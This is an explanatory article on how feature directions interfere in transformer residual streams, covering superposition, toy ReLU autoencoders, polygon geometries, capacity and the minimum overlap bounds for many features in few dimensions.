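# How features reinforce and cancel one another in transformer residual streams

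## Feature directions, the residual stream and what interference means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as its sentiment or language, corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. A model appears to represent many more properties than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. A measurement along one direction therefore also picks up part of whatever else is present, which researchers call interference. Interference may raise or lower the measurement, and either change may help or hurt the model.

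### The residual stream

Transformers alternate between attention layers, which bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and MLP layers (also called feedforward layers), which transform each token's vector on its own. Neither type replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one attention layer and the MLP layer after it perform two additions:

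$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(X), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x$ is the current token's vector and $X$ stands for the vectors of all tokens up to that point. At any depth, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far, each with a coefficient of one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at a given depth is a hidden state. The stream does no processing of its own, and information that one layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

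The sum tends to grow with depth, so each new addition becomes smaller relative to what is already there (*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, 2026). Some newer designs modify the plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes attention residuals, which replace the fixed coefficient of one with content-dependent weights, and hyper-connections, which carry several streams per token and mix them. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models have adopted a simplified form of hyper-connections without the mixing. In that form, each stream is still a running sum, but a learned weight sets how much of each layer's output enters it.

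Layers do not work on the raw sum. Modern models first normalise the hidden state, which keeps training stable. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ to each coordinate:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

The subtraction removes the part of the vector that lies along $(1,1,\dots,1)$, and the division puts the rest on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Many current models use RMSNorm instead, which skips the subtraction. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives its formula as $\gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\,x/|x|$. Omitting the subtraction seems to make little difference, because *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that hidden vectors are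 on average already orthogonal to $(1,1,\dots,1)$, even in models that never subtract the mean.

Elhage and colleagues observe that everything in layer normalisation except the division is fixed, so an analyst can fold it into the weights of the next layer. The divisor depends on the whole hidden state. Suppose a hidden state consists of a single unit vector, and a layer adds a second unit vector at right angles to it. The hidden state is now $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, so after RMSNorm the next layer receives the original vector at about 71% of its former strength, even though the two vectors do not overlap. The scaling factor is positive and the same for every contribution at that token, so it changes their sizes but not their signs or proportions.

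### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, with a value that tells how strongly the property is present. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its feature direction. The standard illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from feature values to the hidden state is linear.

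Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls an even stronger version, in which everything has a universal and cleanly separated direction, "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. No experiment can refute the weak version, because any feature that fails the test might not be one of the linear ones.

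Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify a model, a place in the network, a feature and a dataset for each claim. The choice of feature can determine the result. In a small model trained to predict Othello moves, linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Even 99% accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. To show that, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and check that the output changes accordingly. This matters for interference because overlap along a direction that no later computation depends on does not affect the model's output.

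### What a readout contains

To measure feature $i$, one takes the dot product of the hidden state with a readout direction $v_i$. The result is a single number, the readout. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split it into three terms:

$$h \cdot v_i = f_i\,(w_i \cdot v_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(w_j \cdot v_i) + \xi \cdot v_i$$

The signal, $f_i\,(w_i \cdot v_i)$, is the feature's own contribution. Cross-talk, or interference, is the sum over $j$, which is the contribution of all other active features. The residual term, $\xi \cdot v_i$, is the contribution of $\xi$, the part of the hidden state that the listed features do not account for. Despite its name, this term has no special connection with the residual stream.

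Suppose two features have directions of length one with a cosine of 0.4 between them, and the readout direction for feature 1 is its own direction, $w_1$. If both features have value 1 and we ignore the residual term, the readout is $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$. With a cosine of −0.4, it is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$.

| Value of feature 1 | Value of feature 2 | Readout of feature 1, cosine 0.4 | Readout of feature 1, cosine −0.4 |
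|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

A feature's readout direction can differ from its feature direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. If the "cat" readout is orthogonal to the "happy" direction, and the "happy" readout to the "cat" direction, both values can be read exactly. In the numerical example, let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.4, 0.917)$. The readout direction $(1, -0.436)$ then gives 1 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$, but it is about 9% longer than $w_1$ and can amplify noise by as much. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout direction and another's feature direction, so an overlap between two feature directions does not by itself prove that a later layer suffers interference. Once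 features outnumber dimensions, though, no choice of readout directions can bring all of these readout overlaps to zero while keeping every signal.

### Sign and benefit

Two questions about interference are easy to run together: which way it pushes the readout, and whether the push lowers the model's error.

Interference is constructive if it has the same sign as the feature's own contribution and destructive if it has the opposite sign. Garg and colleagues use "positive" and "negative" for the sign of the inner product $w_j \cdot v_i$ alone, which matches the sign of the interference as long as feature values are never negative. If feature 2 has value −1, a cosine of +0.4 lowers the readout of feature 1 from 1 to 0.6. When feature 1 is absent, its own contribution is zero, so the interference in its readout is neither constructive nor destructive, though it can still cause an error.

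Whether interference helps depends on what the readout should be. Suppose the correct value is 1 when feature 1 is present. Constructive interference that raises the readout to 1.4 is then as wrong as destructive interference that lowers it to 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16 in both cases. Adding a third feature with a cosine of −0.4 brings the readout of 1.4 back to 1, so destructive interference helps in this case.

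Constructive interference helps when a feature's own signal gives too low a readout. If both feature directions are shortened to a squared length of 0.6 and their inner product stays at 0.4, the readout of feature 1 when both features are present is $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, the correct value. When only feature 2 is present, the readout of feature 1 is 0.4 when it should be 0. Compared with directions of the same length at right angles, the overlap removes a squared error of 0.16 whenever the two features occur together and adds the same error whenever feature 2 occurs without feature 1. The overlap therefore reduces the total squared error in the readout of feature 1 if feature 2 appears more often with feature 1 than without it.

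This is why papers can seem to contradict each other. In the 2022 toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features are mostly sparse and independent, so the typical problem is the last row of the table, where feature 1 is absent and feature 2 is present. The models end in a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. It turns −0.4 into the correct answer but lets 0.4 through as a false alarm. "Positive interference" is therefore usually harmful in these models, and the trained models use negative biases to remove it. Correlated features are an exception in the same paper. Models that could not place them at right angles put them close together rather than on opposite sides.

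Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in their study of correlated features, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call interference "constructive" when it both aligns with the signal and aids reconstruction. It is clearer to describe these properties separately, using "constructive" or "destructive" for the sign of the interference and "helpful" or "harmful" for its effect on error.

### Superposition

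In the 2022 toy-model paper, superposition simply meant that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Prieto and colleagues give a stricter definition with two conditions, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if

1. the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other, and
2. a single decoder can recover the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

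$R^2$ measures how well a decoder recovers a feature. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the feature's average value. The decoder may be nonlinear. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" when a linear decoder is enough.

Requiring features to be recoverable excludes the case where two features share exactly the same direction $w$. The hidden state is then $(f_1 + f_2)\,w$, and no decoder can distinguish "only the first is present" from "only the second is present". The directions overlap completely, but the network has lost the distinction between the features instead of storing it compactly.

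Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds to several unrelated features. This does not prove superposition, which requires the feature directions to overlap. Shi and colleagues show this with a rotation. Suppose two features lie along the two axes of a plane, so that each neuron carries one of them. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The first neuron's value is now $0.71f_1 - 0.71f_2$ and the second's is $0.71f_1 + 0.71f_2$, so both neurons respond to both features. But the inner product of the two directions is still zero, so a readout along either one returns its feature without interference.

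The axes mean even less in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The number of features a single coordinate responds to is therefore poor evidence of whether features overlap. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions gives better but still partial evidence. If a layer has more feature directions than dimensions, at least one pair must overlap, but this does not guarantee that the features' values can be recovered.

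### What addition does not guarantee

Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, that the transformer architecture does not by itself justify methods that add vectors to hidden states. Elhage and colleagues' description of the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure" has encouraged the opposite view. A late hidden state is the sum of all earlier layer outputs, but adding a vector $v$ to the stream at a middle layer does not simply change the late state by $v$, or by any simple function of $v$. Every later layer receives a different input, and its output changes through the nonlinear MLPs, the normalisation, and attention to other tokens. Being a sum of layer outputs also does little to distinguish the residual stream, because each hidden state in a network without residual connections is such a sum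 too, with weight one on the latest output and zero on all the others.

Despite this argument, the readout equation still holds at any single hidden state, because splitting the readout into signal, cross-talk and residual is plain arithmetic. But the argument does mean that we can't infer a vector's effect at a later layer from its effect at an earlier one. A vector that raises a readout by 0.4 at layer 10 may raise it by more at layer 20, or not at all, depending on how the layers in between respond.

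Hewitt keeps two assumptions. The first is that the model's predictions are log-linear in the last layer, so linear reasoning is sound there. The second is that additive changes to the stream often carry through to later layers in a useful way, perhaps because residual connections make functions with that property easier to learn. Hewitt treats the second as an empirical regularity that each method's own results have to demonstrate.

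## Interference as noise in toy models with sparse, independent features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers usually cannot tell what the correct value of a readout would be. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter generates the feature values, trains a small network to pass them through fewer dimensions than there are features, and compares the output with the input. When the features are rare and independent, interference in such a network acts mostly as noise. Overlapping directions let the network store more features but cause reconstruction errors, whose size depends heavily on the sign of the overlap.

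### The tied ReLU autoencoder

Most of this research uses or adapts an autoencoder from the 2022 toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input.

1. The input is a list of $n$ feature values $f_1, \dots, f_n$. Each is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others.
2. The network multiplies each feature direction by its feature's value and adds up the results. This gives a hidden vector $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$ with only $d$ dimensions, fewer than $n$.
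3. To read feature $i$, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$, the same direction that wrote the feature. "Tied" refers to this reuse.
4. It adds a bias $b_i$ and applies a ReLU, so the output is $\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$.
5. The loss is $\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, averaged over many inputs. The experimenter chooses the importance $I_i$ of each feature.

Training adjusts the directions and the biases. Because the readout is tied, the inner product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is the interference that each unit of feature $j$ causes in the readout of feature $i$. Like a hidden state in the residual stream, the hidden vector has no special axes, but the toy network only stores features and reads them back. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of superposition from the kind in which a layer computes new features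 with too few neurons.

A positive bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it doesn't store, whatever the input. A negative bias can remove small false readings of a feature it does store.

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and does not use superposition. It gives each of the $d$ most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. Storing one more feature would reduce the error on that feature, but interference would add at least as much error.

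### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case in which the ReLU changes this. Two independent features are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the hidden vector is a single number. The network stores them as an antipodal pair, with opposite directions $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. The hidden value is $h = f_1 - f_2$, and with zero biases the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

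| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Probability | Hidden value | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | $p^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The expected error from storing both features is $2p^2$. If the network instead stores only feature 1 and always outputs 0 for feature 2, it makes an error of 1 whenever feature 2 is present, so the expected error is $p$. At $p = 0.05$, the expected error is 0.005 with both features stored and 0.05 with only one, ten times as much. Outputting the average value of feature 2 instead of 0 lowers the error from 0.05 only to 0.0475.

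All of the pair's error comes from destructive interference, because the two features cancel each other when both are present. With graded values, the cancellation is partial. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.3 leave a hidden value of 0.5, and the outputs are 0.5 and 0.

Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$ and an expected squared error of $p^2$, so the ReLU decoder recovers it with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

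This is about 0.95 at $p = 0.05$ and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A linear decoder does much worse. Each feature contributes half the variance of $f_1 - f_2$, so the best linear prediction of either one has an $R^2$ of exactly 0.5 for any $p$. A low score from a linear classifier therefore does not prove that a network has failed to store a feature.

### Why negative overlap is cheap and positive overlap is costly

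Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, have pairwise inner products of −0.5. If one feature is present with value $t$, the three readouts are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the last two to zero, so recovery is exact without a bias. If two features are present with value $t$, interference from the other halves each readout to $t/2$. If all three are present with value $t$, their directions sum to zero, so the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input and no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

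Like the antipodal pair, the triangle has only negative overlaps. To see why this is an advantage, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features present:

$$L = S^n L_0 + (1-S)\,S^{n-1} L_1 + \dots + (1-S)^n L_n$$

where $L_k$ collects the loss from inputs with exactly $k$ features present. When $S$ is close to 1, the first two terms dominate. $L_0$ is zero unless some bias is positive. In $L_1$ a single feature is present, so the readouts of all other features consist entirely of interference, which the ReLU removes only if it is negative.

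In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ directions can avoid positive overlap altogether, so five features in a plane must have some. If their directions are unit vectors forming a regular pentagon, each has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is present at full strength, its neighbours therefore have false readouts of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes these but also lowers the correct readout from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can restore it. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the correct readout is $1.45 - 0.45 = 1$ and the neighbours' readouts are $0.45 - 0.45 = 0$. Trained networks make the same kind of correction, with a slight negative bias and directions somewhat longer than 1.

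The correction is exact only for features at full strength. A value of 0.5 comes out as about 0.28, and a value of 0.3 disappears. If features vary in strength, the network has to balance avoiding false alarms against preserving weak values. Negative overlaps need no such correction when only one feature is present, because the unwanted readouts are already below zero. When one feature partly cancels another that is present, a negative bias makes the error worse.

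When two neighbours in the corrected pentagon both have value 1, constructive interference raises both outputs to 1.45, for a total squared error of 0.4. If the two features are instead 144 degrees apart, both readouts fall below zero, so both outputs are zero. The absent feature between them has an output of 0.45, and the total squared error is 2.2. Overlaps between features 144 degrees apart cause no error when only one feature is present, but they cause the larger error when two are. An arrangement that suits rare, independent features may therefore work badly for features that often occur together.

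### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present, and the network must avoid reading the other as present too. Interference is simultaneous when both are present and the network must read each at its correct strength. A nonlinearity with a threshold handles alternating interference fairly easily, since this requires separating high readouts from low ones. Simultaneous interference is harder because, if the overlap is positive, a medium readout (one feature present) and a high one (both present) should give the same output, while a low one should give zero.

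For two independent features with probability $p$, exactly one is present with probability $2p(1-p)$ and both are present with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.05$ these are 9.5% and 0.25%. At $p = 0.001$ they are 0.2% and 0.0001%. The benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to $p$. As features become rarer, the loss from alternating interference therefore shrinks no faster than the benefit, while the loss from simultaneous interference becomes negligible by comparison. This is why Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mainly determines whether superposition is worthwhile. It also explains the linear decoder's ceiling of 0.5 in the antipodal pair, since a linear decoder cannot remove alternating interference and so gains no advantage from extra sparsity.

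Features that can never occur together avoid simultaneous interference. Two-word phrases are an example, because a given token can complete "social security" or "prime factors" but not both. If such features are also binary, a plane can in principle hold any number of them, because the pentagon's correction works for any number of evenly spaced directions. With 100 directions, though, the squared length has to be about 507 and the bias about −506, so the correct output is a small difference between two large numbers. In the Pythia language models, Gurnee and colleagues found that large input weights combined with large negative biases were most typical of neurons in early layers, many of which respond to specific phrases.

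Features with graded values are harder to pack, because a weak value of the right feature can look like a strong value of an interfering one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is one reason the 2022 networks rarely put more than five features into two dimensions, while later experiments with binary features fitted many more. But those binary features were also mutually exclusive, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two properties.

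### Phase changes with sparsity and importance

Importance and sparsity determine whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or goes unrepresented. In the two-feature example, let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance $I$. The loss is $Ip$ if only feature 1 is stored, $p$ if only feature 2 is stored, and $(1+I)p^2$ if both are stored as an antipodal pair. With equal importance, the pair is best whenever $p$ is below 0.5. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the pair is best only when $p$ is below about 0.09, because losing the more important feature in a collision then adds much more to the loss. Each of the three losses changes smoothly with $p$ and $I$, but the best arrangement switches abruptly where the two lowest losses cross.

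Elhage and colleagues looked for this switch in trained networks. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. The results formed three regions with fairly sharp boundaries, much as the comparison of candidate solutions predicts. With three features in two dimensions, the network can either pair the third feature with one of the others or pair the other two and give the third its own dimension.

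In larger networks, the arrangement of features changes several times as sparsity increases. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, superposition began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only at higher sparsity.

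A feature's frequency affects the geometry in a similar way. The experimenters started with five features, each present 5% of the time, whose directions formed a regular pentagon. They then changed the frequency of one feature. When it became more common, the other four directions moved away from it. When it became rare enough, the network dropped it and stored the other four features as two antipodal pairs.

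### Polygons, polytopes and fractional dimensions

To describe these arrangements with a single number per feature, Elhage and colleagues define the fraction of a dimension that feature $i$ receives:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 / \|w_i\|^4}$$

$D_i$ compares a feature's own strength with its squared overlaps with all other features. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$, and a feature the network drops counts as 0. In a regular pentagon of unit-length directions, each feature's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5, so $D_i = 1/(1+1.5) = 2/5$.

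| Arrangement | Dimensions | Features | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 3 | 8 | 3/8 |

All of these fractions appeared in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As sparsity increased, many features settled into small groups with the shapes in the table, each group at right angles to the others, instead of spreading evenly over the whole space. The average fraction stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, which is consistent with antipodal pairs being the densest packing without positive overlap.

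Many of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how to place mutually repelling charges on a sphere. This is because, if all stored features have length one and no bias, and only one feature is present at a time, minimising the loss means spreading points on a sphere under a somewhat unusual repulsion. For five charges on an ordinary sphere, the solution is a triangle around the equator with one charge at each pole. In the trained networks, this arrangement appears as two separate groups, a triangle with fractions of 2/3 and an antipodal pair with fractions of 1/2. The groups are at right angles, so features in one cannot interfere with features in the other, which limits how many can interfere at once.

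Elhage and colleagues wrote that these shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to the toy model. Two of them later reported in a note that the shapes are cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts longer.

The fractions also relate to the networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which the ordinary loss doesn't measure. Rare features seldom collide by chance, but an attacker can choose an input in which many features are slightly present, with signs chosen so that their contributions to one readout all add up. Elhage and colleagues tested such attacks at sizes up to a tenth of the average length of an input vector. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

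### What depends on the loss and the activation function

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same fraction a feature's capacity. They prove that the capacities of all features add up to at most $d$, and treat training as dividing a fixed total among the features. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount even when the feature already has almost a full dimension, and none if the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

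To work out the division exactly, they study a different network. Its features have mean zero and variance one, and its target is a single number, $\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The output is the squared length of the hidden vector plus a bias. With the best bias, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i \left(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j} (w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

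where $k$ is the average of $f_i^4$, the fourth moment. The second sum is the cost of interference. Because the inner product appears squared, positive and negative overlap cost the same. Interference in this network is also purely simultaneous, since the unwanted term $2(w_i \cdot w_j) f_i f_j$ is zero unless both features are present.

Features can share dimensions only if their fourth moment $k$ exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Otherwise, each feature gets a full dimension or none. When $k > 3$, the features that share dimensions are those with importance between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the value that makes the capacities add up to $d$. Sparsity widens this range by raising $k$, because a feature that is usually zero needs larger values when present to keep its variance at one. If a feature is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise uniformly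 distributed on an interval centered at zero, then $k = 1.8/p$, so sharing becomes possible below $p = 0.6$. At $p = 0.05$, $k$ is 36, and features can share dimensions even if some are 17 times as important as others.

Shi and colleagues warn against applying this threshold to other models without checking the assumptions. Scherlis and colleagues tested which results carry over by training their own network and the autoencoder with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). With all three activations, features in their own network switched abruptly between no dimension and a full one when sparsity was mild, and shared dimensions when it was stronger. In the autoencoder, capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because of antipodal pairs. In their own network, capacity changed smoothly and all features that shared dimensions belonged to one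 large group instead of many small ones, so superposition does not always produce neat polygons.

The preference for negative overlap depends on the activation function too. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) replace the ReLU with an odd power such as $t^3$, remove the bias, and let feature values be positive or negative with equal probability. Cubing filters out small interference of either sign, since it shrinks false readings of ±0.4 to ±0.064 but leaves a correct reading of 1 unchanged. They prove that, compared with always outputting zero, such a network can reduce the total squared error by at most order $pd$ without superposition. With superposition and extremely sparse features, the reduction is of order $pd^3$. For $d = 10$, that is $1000p$ instead of $10p$, ignoring constants. The optimal linear network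 reduces the error by only order $pd$, so the advantage requires both overlap and a nonlinearity.

Without a bias in the ReLU autoencoder, positive overlap can help. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved exactly the case of two features in one dimension. When the features are dense and both important, the best solution can be $w_1 \approx w_2 \approx 1/\sqrt{2}$, which McGrath called the "confused feature" regime. Each readout is then $(f_1+f_2)/2$. With binary features, constructive interference brings both outputs to the correct value of 1 when both features are present, but both outputs are 0.5 when only one is present. The expected error is $p(1-p)$, or 0.16 at $p = 0.8$, compared with 1.28 for the antipodal pair and 0.8 for storing one feature and outputting 0 for the other.

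The features in this example are independent, so constructive interference can help even without correlation. But two features in exactly the same direction are not in superposition in the stricter sense. The advantage over storing a single feature also depends on the network having no bias. With a bias, it could store one feature, output the average value of the other, and reach the same error of 0.16.

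*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also changes how much superposition a toy network uses.

The polygons come from networks in which only a few features interfere at once. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same tied ReLU autoencoder with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 present in each input. Although all features had identical statistics, narrow networks represented some with directions of normal length and dropped the rest. As the width increased, the share of stored features rose continuously to 100%, without the sudden switches of the two-feature case.

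Each readout in these networks receives positive and negative contributions from dozens of features, and many of them cancel. Guo and colleagues modelled the sum as normally distributed noise with mean zero, and this closely predicted the trained networks' losses. In networks too narrow to store every feature, the loss grew in proportion to the number of features present, because most of it came from dropped features. In networks wide enough to store them all, it grew roughly with the square of that number, as expected if the remaining errors come from features that are present together.

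## How much interference a layer of given width must carry

The polygons in toy models show that training can arrange feature directions to reduce interference, but geometry limits how far any arrangement can reduce it. When features outnumber dimensions, the sum of their squared overlaps has a minimum that depends only on the number of features and the number of dimensions. The effect of these overlaps on a readout depends on how many features are active at once, the signs of their contributions, and how the decoder turns the hidden state back into feature values.

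### The smallest possible overlap

Let $n$ feature directions of length one share $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$. Their inner products form an $n \times n$ matrix, and Shi and colleagues derive a lower bound from its eigenvalues.

1. Each direction's inner product with itself is 1, so the diagonal entries add up to $n$. The eigenvalues have the same sum.
2. At most $d$ eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in a $d$-dimensional space.
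3. If $d$ numbers add up to $n$, their squares have the smallest sum when every number is $n/d$. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least $n^2/d$.
4. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Removing the $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps between different features:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n^2}{d}-n \;=\; \frac{n(n-d)}{d}$$

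The sum counts each pair twice. For five directions in a plane, the bound is $5 \times 3/2 = 7.5$. The regular pentagon reaches this minimum, with 1.5 per direction, as does any other arrangement that covers all dimensions evenly.

Squaring the overlaps removes their signs, so the bound doesn't show whether an arrangement suits a ReLU. Reversing one of the pentagon's directions leaves the total at 7.5 but changes two overlaps from −0.81 to +0.81, which makes them far more likely to cause false alarms.

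Dividing the total by the $n(n-1)$ terms in the sum gives the average squared overlap, and at least one pair must reach the average. This is the Welch bound on the worst pair:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

In 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.011 for 8,192 features and 0.0153 for 100,000. It stays below $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.0156$ however many features there are.

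Random directions come close to this limit on average. Their mean squared overlap is $1/d$, which for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions is about 4% above the minimum. A careful arrangement therefore can't make the typical overlap much smaller, but it can change which features overlap and with what sign.

### A hundred active features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose that 100 of these 100,000 features are active, each with value 1, and that their directions are random. An active feature contributes 1 to its own readout, and each other active feature adds or subtracts about 0.016. Vompa (2026) calculates the size of the summed interference in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. Each overlap has variance $1/d$, and the variances of independent contributions add, so 100 active features cause interference with variance $100/4096 = 0.024$ and standard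 deviation about 0.16.

If all 100 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to $100 \times 0.0156 \approx 1.6$ instead. An absent feature would then have a higher readout than a feature that is present without interference. The overlaps are the same size in both cases, but their sum grows with the square root of the number of active features when the signs are random, and in proportion to that number when the signs are the same. Partial agreement is enough to do damage, since 70 positive and 30 negative contributions already produce interference of about 0.6.

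Even noise of 0.16 causes errors when there are many features to read. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from both 0 and 1. If the noise is normally distributed, an absent feature has about a 0.07% chance of crossing the threshold. With 99,900 absent features, that gives about 69 false alarms, nearly as many as there are active features, while the expected number of missed features is below 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the false alarms to about 6 and increases the expected misses to about 0.5. The best threshold is above 0.5 because absent features far outnumber active ones.

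The calculation assumes that a feature's direction is independent of which other features occur with it, but training need not preserve this independence. Features that often occur together could have overlaps of mostly one sign, which would make their interference much larger than 0.16.

### Tied and untied readouts

A tied readout uses the feature's own direction, while an untied readout may use any direction. Shi and colleagues compare the two for linear decoders when feature values are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. The expected squared error, summed over all features, is at least $n(n-d)/d$ for tied readouts, which equals the minimum total overlap, and at least $n-d$ for untied readouts. When both minimums are reached, the tied error is $n/d$ times the untied error.

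For the pentagon, the error is 7.5 with the tied readout and 3 with the best untied readout. Always outputting zero would give an error of 5, so the tied readout is worse than ignoring the hidden state. The best untied readout keeps the same directions and multiplies every readout by $d/n = 0.4$, which removes 60% of each signal but reduces the interference by the same proportion. A network could also reach an error of 3 by storing two features at right angles and dropping the other three, as the linear toy networks do.

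A linear decoder can therefore explain at most a fraction $d/n$ of the variance of such features on average, or about 4% for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. A feature that is present in one input out of a thousand has a variance of about 0.001, much less than the interference variance of 0.024, so on average the readout barely improves a guess of the feature's value. But the readout is more than six standard deviations higher when the feature is present than when it is absent, so the threshold in the example can still be fairly accurate.

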